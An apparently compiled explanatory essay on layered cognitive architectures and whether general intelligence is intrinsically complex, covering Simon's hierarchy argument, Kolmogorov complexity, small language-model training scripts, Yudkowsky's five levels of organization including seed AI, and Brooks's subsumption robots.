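# Layered architectures of general intelligence and the question whether intelligence is intrinsically complex

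## What a cognitive architecture is, and what it means to call intelligence complex

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. A person who can learn to cook, argue a legal case and find the way through a foreign city has this ability, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite being better than anyone at arithmetic. Psychologists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried for decades to explain general intelligence and to build machines that have it, but they still disagree about how much machinery it requires. They disagree partly about facts and partly because different authors use the words "level" and "complex" to mean quite different things.

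Definitions of general intelligence differ mostly in the standard they use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures artificial general intelligence (AGI) against a well-educated adult, considering both how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. Its list of abilities comes from human intelligence testing. The psychological model behind such lists, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, has three strata: more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, a set of broad abilities above them, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. These strata describe test scores. *g* summarises the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others, and it need not correspond to any one thing in the mind or brain. Generality may also be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-step scale by Kasirzadeh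 and Gabriel, on which a system at the third step masters several domains and a system at the fifth can do every cognitive task a human can.

A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that make up a natural or artificial mind. In *Thoughts on Architecture*, Rosenbloom (2023) traces the word "architecture" from buildings to computers to minds and finds in each a contrast between what stays fixed and what varies. A house stays the same while its furniture changes, and a computer keeps its basic instructions while its programs and data change. In a mind, the architecture would include the way memory stores and retrieves facts, while the facts themselves vary. Rosenbloom summarizes this as system = architecture + variations.

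He also says that designers differ in taste. Some want intelligence to come out of the interactions of a few very general mechanisms, an attitude he compares to a physicist's. Others include a wider range of more complicated mechanisms, which is closer to how a biologist sees the products of evolution. A layered architecture is a cognitive architecture whose parts form levels, with each level either made of parts from the level below or controlling them. One example is the five-level design that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted in 2002. A module is a part of a mind or network that specialises in one kind of task and is largely separable from the rest, so that damage to it leaves most other abilities intact.

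### Levels of description and levels of organization

The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. As *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarizes them, the computational level describes the abstract problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how a physical system carries out those steps. Marr's example was bird flight, which one cannot understand by studying feathers without also studying aerodynamics.

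Sorting is a simpler example. The computational problem is to put a stack of names into alphabetical order. One algorithm takes the names one by one and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Another splits the stack, sorts the halves and merges them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand as two physical realisations of the same kind of process.

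These are levels of description. All three describe the same stack of cards, and none is a part of it. A level of organization is a layer of real structure in the system. Cells form tissues, for example, and tissues form organs. On some theories of the mind, concepts are built from sensory material and thoughts are built from concepts. Leaving the algorithmic level out of a textbook doesn't change how a person sorts the cards, but an animal couldn't exist without its tissues. Marr's three descriptions can also apply to each level of organization. For a concept, one can ask what problem it solves, by what steps, and in which neurons.

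*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Allen Newell and John Anderson, two pioneers of cognitive architectures, both wanted to split Marr's algorithmic level into the algorithms and the architecture that runs them. This split places a cognitive architecture between a particular skill and the hardware. Artificial neural networks, programs that pass numbers through successive rounds of weighted sums, make it harder to separate algorithm from implementation. Engineers call these rounds "layers", a third use of the metaphor, but they do not necessarily correspond to levels of organization.

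### Why complex systems tend to come in levels

The classic argument for expecting levels of organization comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system complex, roughly, when it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that someone who knows the parts and their laws still cannot easily work out what the whole will do. He observed that such systems are very often hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems made of smaller subsystems, down to whatever one chooses to treat as elementary. A hierarchy in this sense does not need anyone in charge, so a book counts as one because it is made of chapters, paragraphs, sentences and words.

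Simon argued that most hierarchies are also *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the parts within a subsystem interact strongly, while the subsystems interact weakly with each other. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

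The same thing can be written as a table of numbers r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. The entry is large for neighbouring cubicles in one room, small for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero where there is no common wall. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, with only small numbers and zeros outside. In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, an observer therefore needs only one thermometer per room.

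The ecologist Simon Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, counts modularity among the ideas that the 1962 paper combines. Near-decomposability supplies a test for modularity, since a part is a module to the extent that its internal connections outweigh its external ones. It also shows that separability comes in degrees and depends on the timescale. For example, rooms can look independent over an hour but affect each other over a week.

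Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers often phone them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the unit he was assembling.

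Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs to add a thousand parts in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million by Simon's figure. Each time he fails, he loses the work of about 100 parts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each needs only ten additions and succeeds about nine times in ten, and he loses the work of about five parts when interrupted. Hora therefore makes 111 times as many assemblies, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per success. Simon combined these ratios to estimate that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long to make a watch (20 × 20,000 / 111 is roughly 3,600, which he rounded up).

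The shortcut underestimates Hora's work, because it assumes five parts per attempt when most of his attempts reach the full ten. The exact expected number of additions needed to complete an unbroken run of n parts is (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01. By this formula, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of nearly 2,000. Hora's advantage is still enormous, but it depends on how often the telephone rings. With one interruption per thousand additions instead of one per hundred, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast.

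Simon did not mean the number as an estimate for biology. He concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on whether there are stable intermediate forms along the way, and that no watchmaker is needed to assemble them. Of all possible complex systems, hierarchies are the ones that have had time to appear. He applied the same argument to human problem solving. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each by blind trial takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. A partial result that the solver can recognise as progress plays the same role as the click, or as Hora's subassembly.

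Applying this argument to minds requires care. Simon conceded that people might see hierarchies everywhere partly because complex systems without them are too hard to understand and so escape notice. The parable also concerns things assembled one part at a time, whereas a neural network has all its adjustable numbers from the start, set at random, and training changes them together. Levels might still appear in such a network, but the parable gives no particular reason to expect them.

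### Complexity as the length of a description

Simon defines complexity in terms of parts and their interactions. Mathematicians also measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This measure is called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. As an example, we can compare two strings of 32 digits, the second of which records the tosses of a coin.

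    01010101010101010101010101010101
    01101000111010110010111101000110

In the programming language Python, `print("01"*16)` produces the first string, and that program is 14 characters long. The second string almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so any program for it must contain the 32 digits in some form. Extending the first string to a million digits adds only four characters to its program, while a million coin tosses need about a million bits. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, however long the string. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice one can only set an upper limit on an object's complexity, by giving a program that produces it.

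The two measures can give opposite results. The coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity a string of that length can have, but no organization. An object with many interacting parts may also have a short description. Simon illustrated this with an array of 64 letters that repeats its own blocks, which he described in 35 symbols. He remarked that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description.

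Simon also distinguished between describing a state and describing a process, which matters a good deal for arguments about intelligence. Defining a circle as the set of points at an equal distance from a centre describes a state, as a blueprint does. A circle can also be described by instructions for drawing it: fix one arm of a compass and turn the other until it returns to its starting point. This describes a process, as a recipe does, and a short recipe can produce something whose blueprint would be very long. Simon thought genetic material was largely a recipe of this kind.

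### Four things that could be simple or complex

"Intelligence is complex" can be a claim about any of four things: the definition of what intelligence achieves, the learning procedure that turns experience or data into a competent system, the finished system, or the data and surroundings the system learns from. A small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, illustrates all four.

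In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains such a model and generates text with it, using no outside software libraries. The training data are about 32,000 first names. The network has 4,192 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At each step the script takes one name and has the network assign a probability to every possible next character, given the characters before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct character, averaged over the name. The script uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then changes each one slightly in that direction, a form of gradient descent. Over 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for assigning equal probability to all 27 symbols, to about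 2.37, and the network produces invented names such as "kamon" and "karia".

Here the definition of success is a single formula. The 200 lines of code specify the learning procedure, including the design of the network. The finished system is 4,192 parameters, all set by training. Karpathy mentions some regularities they capture, for instance that "qu" tends to occur together and that three consonants in a row are rare. These facts about names appear nowhere in the code, and the same program would have produced a different network from a list of cities. Because the script fixes the starting point of its random number generator, the code and the list of names together determine the result. In Kolmogorov's terms, any information in the parameters that isn't in those 200 lines came from the names.

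Larger models widen the gap in size between the code and the trained model it produces. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) covers every step of building a small chatbot, including its web page, in 8,304 lines of code. Willison (2025) noted that the $100 version has about 561 million parameters. The same project produced a version with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Making the network deeper mostly requires changing one number in the code. A thousandfold increase in the size of the trained model may therefore add almost nothing to the length of the code.

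How much this shows is debatable. *nanochat* relies on large software libraries that its line count excludes, and it falls far short of the leading models. Karpathy lists what those models add: trillions of carefully filtered and mixed tokens, hundreds of billions of parameters, training settings that have to be exactly right, and further training on conversations and scored answers. He thinks none of this changes the core algorithm. Someone who thinks intelligence takes a lot of design could reply that these additions are the design. The 200-line program shows that a learning procedure can be very short and still produce something nobody wrote by hand. But it only produces plausible names, so we can't infer from its length how long the shortest recipe for a general intelligence would be.

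We can conclude even less about the complexity of intelligence from a short definition of it. "Win at chess" fully states a goal but doesn't help anyone reach it. Similarly, Solomonoff induction is a compact mathematical ideal of prediction, but a formula for ideal performance belongs to Marr's computational level, and the algorithm still has to be found.

Researchers who have written about the complexity of general intelligence take three positions. Some hold that it is a large system of specialised, interdependent parts arranged in levels, and that building it means designing many of those parts. Others hold that it follows from one simple principle, or from a simple learning procedure that acquires its complexity from data. A third group denies that there is a single general ability to build.

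## Yudkowsky's five levels of organization

The most detailed argument for the many-parts view is Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter of more than a hundred pages. In it he tried to explain what human intelligence consists of, why evolution produced it and how programmers might build something like it. He wrote the chapter as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and put a draft online in April 2002. Springer published it in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2006, with a 2007 copyright date.

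Yudkowsky starts from the anatomy of the human brain, which has about a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them. Anatomists divide the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into 52 areas on each side. He concludes that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and that no simple principle lies behind it. He calls intelligence a supersystem, a system of interdependent subsystems, each specialised for an internal function.

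Yudkowsky uses "internal function" to mean something like the work of the heart. The heart moves oxygen around the body, and everything an animal does, including hunting, depends on that, so removing the heart kills the animal rather than making it a slightly worse hunter. He thinks the mind has such parts too, such as the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. They don't correspond one-to-one to skills like chess or arithmetic, so he doubts that combining programs for separate skills would ever produce a general intelligence.

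### Physics envy

Physicists have often found a single equation behind many different phenomena. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers spent most of fifty years hoping to do the same for the mind, a hope he calls "physics envy". Researchers would pick one property of human thought, such as its use of deduction or the brain's parallel processing, and expect everything else to follow. When it didn't, the next project started from another property. He objects that everyone already knows the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeros, and that the difficulty lies in arranging them.

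He also argues that simple methods are popular because new projects can easily pick them up. Search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms all work without a large stock of other machinery. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which used rules of thumb to rewrite its own rules of thumb, was much harder to copy. Almost nobody reused its ideas, although Yudkowsky considers its results unprecedented. He grants that neural networks are *generic*, because one can train them on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution and the computer is fast enough, but he denies that this makes them general.

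Yudkowsky thinks a mind needs the right subsystems doing the right things. He doesn't see complexity as the missing key to intelligence, and he considers complexity for its own sake worse than useless. He applies the motto "necessary but not sufficient" to every proposal, including his own.

The record of failure is only weak evidence against a simple principle, though. Yudkowsky himself thought that a human brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002. If he was right, even a correct simple principle might have failed on the machines of the time. He says that more elaborate projects, in which researchers tried to program concepts and reasoning by hand, had also "failed profoundly", and he blames that on a different mistake.

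### Leaving out a level

That mistake is to build a high-level process without the levels underneath it. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who want a machine to add but don't know how a processor does it. They enter every sum as a separate fact, such as 2 + 2 = 4 or 21 + 16 = 37. To cover all pairs of 32-bit numbers (whole numbers of up to 32 binary digits), they need 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 entries, about eighteen billion billion. A processor works one level down, on the digits. In each column it handles two digits and a carry, which can combine in only eight ways, and it repeats this for 32 columns.

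He believes that AI's "commonsense problem", the apparently endless list of obvious facts that a reasoning program lacks, often has the same cause. A classical program needs a rule to conclude that someone who has walked from A to B and then to C has travelled from A to C, whereas a person can see this by picturing the path. The program's word for a hamburger is just a label linked to other labels. If someone randomly renamed all the labels, nobody could tell from the links which one had meant "hamburger" and which "chair".

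Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since it doesn't prove that AI's real troubles come from missing levels. It also gives less support than he might like to the view that intelligence is complex, because the rule his imaginary researchers left out is very short. In Kolmogorov's terms, their list is a needlessly long description of something that has a short program. Someone who believes intelligence rests on one simple principle could use the same comparison.

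### From code to deliberation

Yudkowsky calls his theory "deliberative general intelligence". It has five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

The code level is whatever the programmers write directly, and its human counterpart is neurons and their wiring. Yudkowsky wants to keep knowledge and problem-solving methods out of this level. Programmers are used to solving a problem themselves and then coding the solution, but a general intelligence has to find solutions its programmers never thought of. Ordinary code is also fragile. Changing one random bit can crash a program, whereas a small disturbance in a neural network usually makes it only slightly worse. The designers of an AI would have to deliberately add the tolerance that neurons have naturally.

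Neurons are slow, however. Yudkowsky takes 200 signals a second as their limit, so a mental act that lasts less than a second can have at most 200 consecutive steps, and the brain has to do a great deal at once. A computer could instead run much longer chains of steps. He still pictures the overall flow of human thought as serial. Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience, disagreed in his reply to the draft, *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Houston, 2002). He wrote that cognition is quite parallel at all levels, apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech, and that some neurons can fire about 1,000 times a second.

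A sensory modality is a sense together with the machinery that interprets it. In human vision, about 105 million light-sensitive cells in the retina feed a nerve of about a million fibres. Successive stages then pick out contrasts, edges, motion, colour and eventually objects, each working on the features found by the previous one. Yudkowsky adds that the same layers must run in reverse. Someone who imagines a face starts with high-level features and fills in lower-level ones, using what he calls feature controllers. In cats, according to one estimate, about ten million fibres run from the visual cortex back to an earlier relay station, but only about one million run forward. This fits his idea, but he acknowledges that his theory needs feature controllers and that neuroscience had not established any. Houston cited research attributing another role to the backward fibres, that of controlling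 image contrast.

Yudkowsky sees the main job of a modality as recognising that a thing is the same when the signals from it change. He takes an example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, so an eye with three kinds of colour receptor can't tell them all apart. But natural daylight varies along only three dimensions (light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green). Three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for the lighting, which is why a lemon looks much the same colour at noon and at sunset. An AI wouldn't need human senses. Yudkowsky suggests starting with a modality for simulated billiard balls, for a 100-by-100 Go board or, hardest of all, for program code, so that the AI could recognise two differently written programs as the same algorithm.

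Early AI researchers mostly did without senses. Yudkowsky notes that this didn't work, but that the failure alone doesn't show an AI needs senses, since the same reasoning would require it to walk on two legs. He objects instead that a mind without senses has no raw material for concepts and nowhere to imagine anything.

Concepts are reusable patterns that a mind learns from experience and keeps in long-term memory. Yudkowsky calls the core of each concept its kernel. The kernel for "red" has to recognise red things and also turn an imagined lemon red while keeping its shape, shading and texture. A kernel also needs enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, and the mind must be able to learn it from examples without an impossible amount of computation. Yudkowsky thinks meeting all these demands at once is the fundamental difficulty of building such a system.

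Yudkowsky has a rough solution for "red". Suppose an AI has to find the keys to a lock, and all the right keys are red. It notices that their colours form a tight cluster and stores the cluster's centre and spread. It then counts a new colour as red if it is close enough to the centre, and it imagines a red object by giving the object the central colour.

"Five" is harder, because number may not be among the features that the senses report. Here Yudkowsky proposes that the AI remember one group of five things and pair its members off with those of a new group. If nothing is left over on either side, the new group also has five. The AI would already have learned about pairing from simpler tasks, such as putting pegs into holes. It would be easier to program a counter, but a counter for billiard balls wouldn't count groups of balls, or sounds, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer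 had thought of those as well. The AI can also take the learned version apart and change it. If it allows leftovers in the new group, "five" becomes "five or more", and if it allows them in the remembered group, "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky's text has these two the wrong way round.)

Thoughts are structures that a mind puts together from concepts for the occasion, as a speaker puts together a sentence from words. They change what the mind is picturing, and the changed picture prompts further thoughts. Some mental processes, which Yudkowsky calls sequiturs, suggest thoughts such as "that X is a Y". Others check whether the suggestion connects with anything interesting, such as an open question. Classical AI programs often worked by looking for a belief of the form "A leads to B", where B was the goal, and then making A the new goal. Yudkowsky accepts this as one sequitur among many but points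 out that it depends on concepts to describe the goal, beliefs learned from experience, and imagery in which to try the result. Houston asked why Yudkowsky never mentioned working memory, the short-term store where psychologists say people hold words and images, since his description fitted it perfectly.

Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan, discover or design something. Someone designing a bicycle might think first of good transport, then of fast propulsion, pushing against the ground, a wheel, and finally spokes and tyres. Yudkowsky rejects writing deliberation as a fixed program because he wants it to survive interruptions. A mind that can't explain something should be able to note the puzzle and think about something else. Given the sentence "This sentence is false", it might alternate between judging it true and judging it false, notice the loop,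 and start thinking about the loop itself. He adds that nobody will know whether this works until someone tries it.

### Picturing a triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky asks readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. Others may see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle.

The words "triangular light bulb" call up two concepts, and grammar determines that "triangular" modifies "light bulb", so together they form a small thought. The concept "triangular" must contribute only its shape, though a remembered triangle also has a colour and a line width. Because a triangle is flat and a bulb is three-dimensional, the mind substitutes a related concept, the pyramid. The visual modality then fills in the picture, from high-level features to low-level ones. Sharp glass cuts, so the mind rounds off the bulb's edges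 to complete the image. Yudkowsky estimates that all this takes less than a second.

Neurons carry out every step in a human, as code would in an AI. Deliberation plays little part, though it would if someone then asked how to manufacture a triangular light bulb. A classical program that stored "triangular" and "light bulb" as bare labels could join the labels, but it would have nothing to make a pyramid from and no way to notice its sharp edges.

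Yudkowsky offers the exercise as an illustration and warns that introspection is unreliable. The exercise makes it plausible that ordinary concepts have a lot of internal structure. It doesn't establish how much of that structure someone would have to design, since people learn about glass and triangles after they are born.

### Four ways a model can fit the world

Yudkowsky distinguishes four grades of fit between a mind's model and the world, which he calls bindings. His simulated billiard balls can illustrate them. An AI has a *sensory* binding if something in its model corresponds to the positions of the balls. It has a *predictive* binding if it can also work out where they will be after a collision, and a *decisive* binding if it can predict the results of several given shots and choose the best. It has a *manipulative* binding if it can start from the position it wants and invent a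 series of shots that leads there.

The stronger grades are harder to fake. A programmer can always claim that a symbol stands for a ball, but the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's head. That claim isn't enough if the AI has to move real balls to chosen places.

Inventing an action differs from choosing one mainly in the number of possibilities. With twenty available actions, a mind can predict the result of each. But there are 26^7, or about eight billion, strings of seven letters like Yudkowsky's example "mkrznye", and each further letter multiplies the number by 26. Trying them all soon becomes hopeless, so the mind needs knowledge of causes that it can follow backwards from the goal to the action. Yudkowsky considers this necessary for intelligence in the full human sense.

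The four bindings describe what an intelligent system achieves, which puts them at Marr's computational level. They don't require five levels, since a system with one learned mechanism could pass the same tests. The five levels are Yudkowsky's hypothesis about how people pass those tests.

### How evolution added one layer at a time

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting so many parts is evolutionary. He takes much of the argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that the mind is modular. The central idea is the complex functional adaptation, a trait that works only when many separately inherited parts are present together. In his simplified example, an eye needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve. A separate gene produces each part, and 20 per cent of the population carries each gene. The chance of being born with all five is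 then 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125.

Natural selection can do very little with such a rare combination. Only one in 625 animals with the lens gene also has the other four (0.2^4), so the gene helps hardly any of its carriers. If the other four are already universal, the lens gene helps every carrier and can spread. New parts therefore have to build on parts that nearly the whole species already has. Each also has to be useful when it first appears, because selection can't favour a gene for what it will make possible later. The calculation doesn't mean that eyes are unlikely to evolve. Yudkowsky says they may have begun as a single light-sensitive spot on the skin, which is useful by itself.

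So if general intelligence is a complex functional adaptation, nearly all healthy people have the same basic machinery. Yudkowsky therefore wants AI researchers to study what separates a human from an amoeba instead of what makes some people cleverer than others. His argument shows that an adaptation with many interdependent parts will be universal in a species, but it doesn't show that a universal ability must have many interdependent parts.

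He thinks the levels of the mind accumulated in the same way. A second stage of feature detectors would be far too complicated to evolve all at once, but it may take only a few small steps if the first stage already exists. Concepts similarly needed modalities. Our ancestors' brains were very complex before they became general, and general intelligence appeared last, when the necessary parts had all evolved for other reasons. This is rather like Hora's method of making watches in Simon's parable, except that Hora's subassemblies only have to hold together, while an evolved part has to be useful.

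Evolution also leaves odd designs in place, because it can't make several changes at once that help only in combination. DNA has 64 three-letter codons, but they stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the redundant codons to a new amino acid would ruin nearly everything in the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Yudkowsky suspects that the mind's reliance on its senses has a similar history. We may imagine things with our visual circuits because those circuits already existed, whereas a human designer would have built a separate system.

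### Starting with a primitive but complete mind

Human designers can plan ahead and make many changes together, so Yudkowsky expects them to build crude versions of all the necessary subsystems at the start, forming what he calls a "complete but imbecilic mind". Evolution added general intelligence to brains that were already very complex, whereas an AI project would start with a primitive general intelligence and develop it into a complex one. Even slight intelligence would help with the rest of the work. Yudkowsky insists that "primitive" doesn't mean simple, because a mind far less intelligent than a human could still need an enormous amount of machinery.

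He calls an AI designed to understand and modify itself a *seed AI*, and he gives it several advantages over people. Computer chips can execute billions of sequential steps per second, compared with 200 for a neuron. An AI could have a sense for program code, which human programmers lack, so he compares them to blind painters. It might also inspect its own concepts, share memories directly with other AIs and absorb new hardware. By his figures, the capacity of the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold in the five million years between Australopithecus and modern humans. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes log2(6) × 1.5 ≈ 3.9 years.

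Self-improvement is the advantage that interests Yudkowsky most. Knowledge has always made it easier for people to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed much the same. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves the process that produces the gains. He warns against using human history to predict how fast this would go. At first, a seed AI would do no more than an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes programs run faster without changing their design. Later it might improve a few of its components while humans still did most of the work. Its improvements would regularly lead to further ones only once they made it noticeably more intelligent.

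Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to stay at the human level for long. Humans are merely the first animals clever enough to study their own evolution, and he sees no reason why intelligence should have a limit exactly there. But people still have to design a mind first, because in his view a seed AI begins to benefit from self-improvement only once it has some intelligence to use. He therefore spends most of the chapter on the five levels.

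### Complex minds and complex recipes

Yudkowsky argues most convincingly that the finished system is complex. Adult brains have many different areas, vision works in stages, and people combine concepts in intricate ways. But adults have had years of experience, and much of the complexity in Yudkowsky's account comes from learning. He describes the complexity of modalities as bounded and that of concepts and thoughts as open-ended.

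The learning procedure could still be simple. In Yudkowsky's account, even modalities, the most innate of the middle three levels, aren't fully specified by genes. Genes supply an initial pattern and a "self-wiring algorithm", and reliable features of the environment determine the rest. The 52 areas of the cortex could therefore come from 52 separate designs or from one rule that produces different circuits from different inputs, and we can't tell which by counting them. The heart analogy doesn't settle the question either. If a system stops when we remove a part, the part is necessary, but a simple training procedure could have produced it.

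The size of the human genome slightly limits how the mind could be built. Yudkowsky gives it as 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. Even one bit for each of a hundred trillion neural connections would take about 17,000 times as much, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They must work more like a recipe, in Simon's sense, with growth and experience filling in the details. Although the same DNA also has to provide for the rest of the body, 750 megabytes could still hold thousands of separately evolved mental mechanisms. It could also hold one short learning rule and very little else about the mind.

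Yudkowsky comes closest to arguing for a complex learning procedure when he discusses concepts. He says it is easy to see how to train a neural network to recognise red, but not how to train one to imagine a red lemon. If redness is the only measure of success, a flat red patch in the shape of a lemon will score better than a convincing picture of a red lemon. He therefore suspects that people have a repertoire of special methods for forming concepts, and strongly doubts that they form them by training general-purpose networks. This is a better argument than the appeal to anatomy, because it rests on a specific task that a simple procedure ought to fail. He allows, though, that general-purpose networks could conceivably learn the task.

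The argument from accretion is mostly about how intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky says that designers needn't follow the same route, and that it wasn't absurd for early researchers to try building AI without senses. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he had still been looking to the human brain for inspiration. His one reason for layers that would also apply to machines is that a series of small, smooth steps is easier to compute and to learn from than one large opaque step. This is a reason to want layers in the finished system, but a training procedure might produce them without anyone designing each one.

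Evolution produced general intelligence through mutation, recombination and selection, with no understanding of the result. This is awkward for Yudkowsky's view that a mind needs so much deliberate design. He acknowledged the problem and said that an AI might in theory also reach general intelligence from an unintelligent starting point. He still thought that designing a mind was the better strategy, partly because he saw no way to give an unintelligent process human moral standards.

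Yudkowsky calls his account descriptive rather than constructive. It describes what the parts do but doesn't specify them well enough for a programmer to write them, so nobody could remove one of the five levels and see what stopped working. He intended to test the theory by trying to build a mind as soon as his institute had the funding.

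## Other layered designs for a mind

Sixteen years before Yudkowsky's draft, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had built a robot whose upper layers could be removed to see what stopped working. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the control program by behaviour. Each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors and by itself makes the robot do something. Most robot builders of the time arranged the program as a chain, in which one part interpreted the sensor readings, the next built a model of the surroundings, another made a plan, and the last parts moved the motors. A robot built that way couldn't do anything until the whole chain existed.

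Brooks listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At higher levels it would make maps, notice changes, reason about objects, carry out plans that change the world, and finally predict how objects behave and adjust its plans. Brooks built level 0 first, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. He then added the next layer on top. He named the method the subsumption architecture because each new layer takes over part of the job of the layers below while they keep running.

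### A robot that wanders

The robot, Allen, carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance, so a box one metre away pushed four times as hard as a box at two metres. The layer added up these forces, and if the total was large enough, the robot turned and drove in the direction of the combined force. A separate reflex stopped it when something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in an open space and moved away when somebody came near. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

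The second layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so, combines it with the repulsive force that level 0 has already calculated, and sends the result to the motors. Level 0 still sends its own escape commands, but the new layer *suppresses* them, replacing them with its own for a short time. If the new layer stops sending commands, those from level 0 get through again. The stopping reflex works as before.

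The third layer picks a distant goal and sends headings that replace the random ones. Because the lower layers may push the robot off course to avoid an obstacle, the third layer has to track how far the wheels have moved and correct for the detour. Brooks wanted to use cameras to find goals but hadn't finished that program, so he used sonar instead, which occasionally led the robot to pick a goal behind a wall. Allen would then drive forward until the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall, and stop. After a few idle seconds, another part of the third layer started looking for a new goal.

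No part of this system is in charge of the rest, and it has no shared memory or central model of the room. Wandering is a second behaviour that uses obstacle avoidance but isn't made of it, whereas thoughts in Yudkowsky's design are made of concepts.

A later paper, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), described a family of such robots. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. The program that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the program that controlled the arm. The arm started moving when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so Herbert also took cans that people handed to it. Brooks explained that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that checks its surroundings often enough doesn't need to store a description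 of them.

It is unclear whether this supports or undermines the view that intelligence needs many parts. Brooks wanted every part to be simple, and he thought that complicated behaviour often just reflects a complicated environment. The whole program for Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that chased moving objects, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. But he made a robot more capable by adding another behaviour, which someone had to design. He listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate among the problems his approach had to solve soon.

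Brooks expected the upper levels to be easier than the lower ones. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because most of evolution's time went to moving and sensing, he concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once those are in place. He knew the same dates could also suggest that symbols were the key invention, after which everything sped up. He replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair point about getting around a room in 1990, but it didn't show that reasoning was easy to add.

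His robots went only part of the way up his list. One of them, Toto, could map a building from its walls and corridors and find its way to a chosen place, which is roughly level 3. It did this with a map spread over many small programs, with no central store. None of the robots he described reasoned about objects in general. The approach did well commercially at the lower levels. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) traces the Roomba vacuum cleaner, now in millions of homes, to an idea he had in December 1984.

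### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who was also at MIT, was much more definite that a mind needs many parts. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought intelligence came from a great variety of methods, each with its own faults. According to his Academy of Achievement biography, he and his colleague Seymour Papert held that this variety was necessary because different tasks need fundamentally different mechanisms.

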